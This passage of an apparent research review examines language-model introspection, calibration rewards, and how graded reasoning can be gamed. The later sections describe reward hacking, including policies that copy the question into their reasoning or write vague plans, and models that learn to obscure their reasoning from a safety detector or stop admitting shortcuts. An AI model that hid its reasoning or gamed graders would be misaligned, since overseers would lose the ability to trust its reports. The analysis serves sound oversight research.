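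Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that comparisons like these hide a real advantage. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activations or another model's. Across whole test sets, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models they studied were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions, so a probe can predict Llama's success fairly well just by detecting whether Gemma, a model from Google, is likely to succeed.

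They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave better predictions. When the test included a larger fourth model, the AUROC advantage for the three original models was between 0.015 and 0.034. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that the activations reflect whether the model has retrieved a fact. In mathematics, there was no consistent advantage at any layer.

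This suggests that a model has a little private information about its factual knowledge. A probe can extract that information, but the model may not use it when it states a confidence. The lack of an advantage in mathematics matters more here because much of the research on metacognitive rewards uses mathematics problems. However, the probes read the activations before the model began solving the problem, so they could not detect anything it might notice halfway through a derivation.

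*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to explanations of behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program that returns random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the misleading names had caused the error. The researchers collected many such experiments and trained models to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change their own behaviour.

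The training improved the models' predictions about themselves, even on new kinds of prompt. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on data about each other as well as about themselves, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the improvement gave no sign of privileged access. Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that saw only the transcript, also did about as well as the trained models.

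Other researchers reach more favourable conclusions. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces a benchmark meant to separate real self-modelling from inferences an outside observer could make, and reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a model trained to interpret another model's activations usually does better if it starts as a copy of that model. The findings may differ partly because the models have to predict different things. The evidence against privileged access is strongest when models predict whether their answers are correct, which is what calibration rewards train them to do.

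### Reading and controlling internal activations

A more direct approach is to measure a model's activations and test whether the model can report or change them. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong et al., 2025) adapts neurofeedback, in which people see a readout of their own brain activity and try to change it.

The experiments used sentences describing moral and immoral acts, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". For each sentence, a program measured the model's activations along a chosen direction and turned the result into a label of 0 or 1. The model saw a series of labeled sentences and then had to predict the label of a new one. In other tests, it had to produce activations that matched a given label, either by writing its own sentence or while processing one the researchers supplied.

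The models could do all of this to some degree. Llama-3.1-8B predicted labels more accurately as it saw more examples. It did best when the direction separated moral from immoral sentences, and worse on directions that had no clear meaning and accounted for little of the variation in its activations. Control was much weaker when the model couldn't choose its own words, but control generally increased with model size. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and control a small part of their internal activity.

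But a model could predict a label for morality just by judging the sentence, as any reader could. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this by shuffling the moral labels before computing the direction. The direction was still a property of the model's activations, but it no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. For directions based on variation in the activations, a simple classifier given only the input embeddings of the words did as well as the model or better.

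Aoki and colleagues removed the same shortcut from the control test. They told the model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximize a score from 0 to 100, without revealing that the score came from its activations. In one condition the score rose as the activations became more positive in sentiment, in another it rose as they became more negative, and in a third it was random. A model that could control its activations should have moved them in opposite directions in the first two conditions. In the main sentiment test, the activations drifted towards positive sentiment in all three. Across four models and three datasets, some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

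The models' failure on this test removes much of the support for the earlier positive result, as do the experiments by Singh and colleagues. But it doesn't prove that models have no control, because the test was very demanding. Ji-An and colleagues note that neurofeedback in people and animals typically takes hours or days and involves lasting changes in the brain, while these models had only the conversation to learn from.

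Anthropic found that Claude models could sometimes detect when researchers had added a vector representing a concept to their activations. Singh and colleagues also re-examined this finding, running a similar experiment on four open models and adding a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported that someone had altered their activations in this condition too, so they seem to have detected that something was unusual but not what caused it.

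Singh and colleagues think introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own states, so accuracy would not be enough to show it even if the models had told the conditions apart. In their view, a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal value passes a threshold could be accurate without representing those states. This requirement matters less for designing rewards than for claims about what models are, since a reliable warning is useful whatever mechanism produces it.

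Human self-knowledge is not a fully reliable standard. Singh and colleagues point out that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour, and judge whether they will remember something from cues such as how familiar it feels. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Steyvers and Peters still see important differences between human and machine metacognition, including how far feedback and training can improve it and whether it is a general ability or specific to each task. The results on predicting correctness tend to support task-specific ability in models, since the advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found was limited to facts, and the predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained performed somewhat worse on new datasets.

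### Satisfying the grader without the skill

A reward that compares a self-report with a fact is much harder to exploit than one based on a grader's opinion. Under the Brier score, a policy can increase its reward on a given set of answers only by stating more accurate probabilities, though it may do this just by recognizing hard topics. But when a grader scores a plan, the policy can increase its reward by improving the text the grader sees without improving anything else.

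The rewards in this table differ in how much they depend on facts. The last column gives the easiest way to raise each score without learning the intended skill.

| Reward | What decides the score | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR's Brier score | whether the answer is right | learn which kinds of question are hard |
| CIR | the policy's own answer probabilities | put the decisive step as late as possible |
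| SR | whether another model's guess depends on seeing the question | repeat the question in the reasoning |
| MaR's regulation reward | a grader's view of whether the text fits the plan | write a vague plan, or one that fits the answer |

CIR is objective, but a policy trained on it would earn more reward by leaving out a final check, because CIR doesn't measure what its designers care about. A reward therefore has to be not only objective but also something a designer would want the policy to maximize.

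Ryu and colleagues still provide the clearest measured gap between a grader's score and an independent judgement, which they found when they rewarded coverage alone. Their experiment rewarded the content of answers, not self-monitoring. MaR's measurements can't reveal such a gap, because the same grader supplied the reward and scored the process after training.

Yu and colleagues show how to look for such a gap. They worried that a policy rewarded for SR would copy the question into its reasoning, so the other model would no longer need to see the question. They evaluated the trained policy with a stricter version of SR, which also removes any paraphrase of the question from the reasoning, and the score still improved. This rules out only one shortcut, but it is a stronger check than reusing the measure the policy was trained on.

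Explanations can also become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no about particular edits, and also to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour. They then gave these explanations to other models and asked them to predict the results of the experiments. The explanations helped weak models but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The models that wrote the explanations learned by imitation, not from a grader's reward, but a grader that valued specific detail might well have scored the explanations highly.

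The same method could provide a better reward for explanations. If a policy claims that a parameter's name misled it, a program can change the name, sample new responses and count the errors. The reward would then depend on how the policy behaves. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at about $1 to $2 with a leading commercial model and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one. That is affordable for a few thousand examples but would be expensive for the hundreds of thousands of rollouts in a run like MaR's.

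### Grading text that overseers read

Developers read a model's reasoning, or have another model read it, partly to catch misbehaviour that the final answer doesn't reveal. If training rewards reasoning for how it looks, a model can get a higher reward by continuing to do what the grader penalises but no longer writing it down. The reasoning then becomes less informative to the people overseeing the model. Ji-An and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which OpenAI's reasoning models learned to obscure their reasoning when rewarded for satisfying a safety detector.

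MaR's shortcut penalty could have this effect on a small scale. Suppose the model reaches the right answer in all eight rollouts by recognizing the question, and all eight contain the same facts. Four include an admission that the model skipped the plan. The other four describe the planned steps as if the model had taken them. If the grader gives every rollout full marks for consistency and flags only those that admit the shortcut, the regulation reward is 0.7 for those four and 1 for the others. Their advantages are −1 and +1, so training would discourage admitting the shortcut but not taking it. A grader that could detect hidden shortcuts would avoid this, but the text contains little evidence of them.

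There is also a good case for grading a visible plan. Chen and colleagues argue that their format makes the intermediate steps observable. A short plan is easier to review than thousands of tokens of unstructured reasoning. Reasoning can also become less informative when it is left ungraded. Under the outcome-only reward that Yu and colleagues used, it became less sufficient for an outside reader on 17 of 40 tasks, while rewards for CIR and SR made it more useful.

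The risk depends on what the grader rewards. Penalizing a model for admitting something undesirable encourages it to hide such things. If the grader instead rewards the model for including the steps that determine its answer, the model is encouraged to disclose them, at least when it has no reason to hide them. Yu and colleagues tested only harmless puzzles, so their results don't show what a model would do if stating the real reason for an action lowered its reward.

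A designer could reduce the risk by having the policy state its plan separately and hiding the rest of its reasoning from the grader. For an agent that uses tools, a program could then compare the plan with a log of the agent's actions. If the plan for a clinical case includes looking up a drug interaction, the program can check the log for that lookup, and no grader has to judge whether the text sounds faithful. This works less well when the policy solves a problem entirely in its own reasoning, because the text is then the only record. Training on the plan could also still change the hidden reasoning, because the same parameters produce both.
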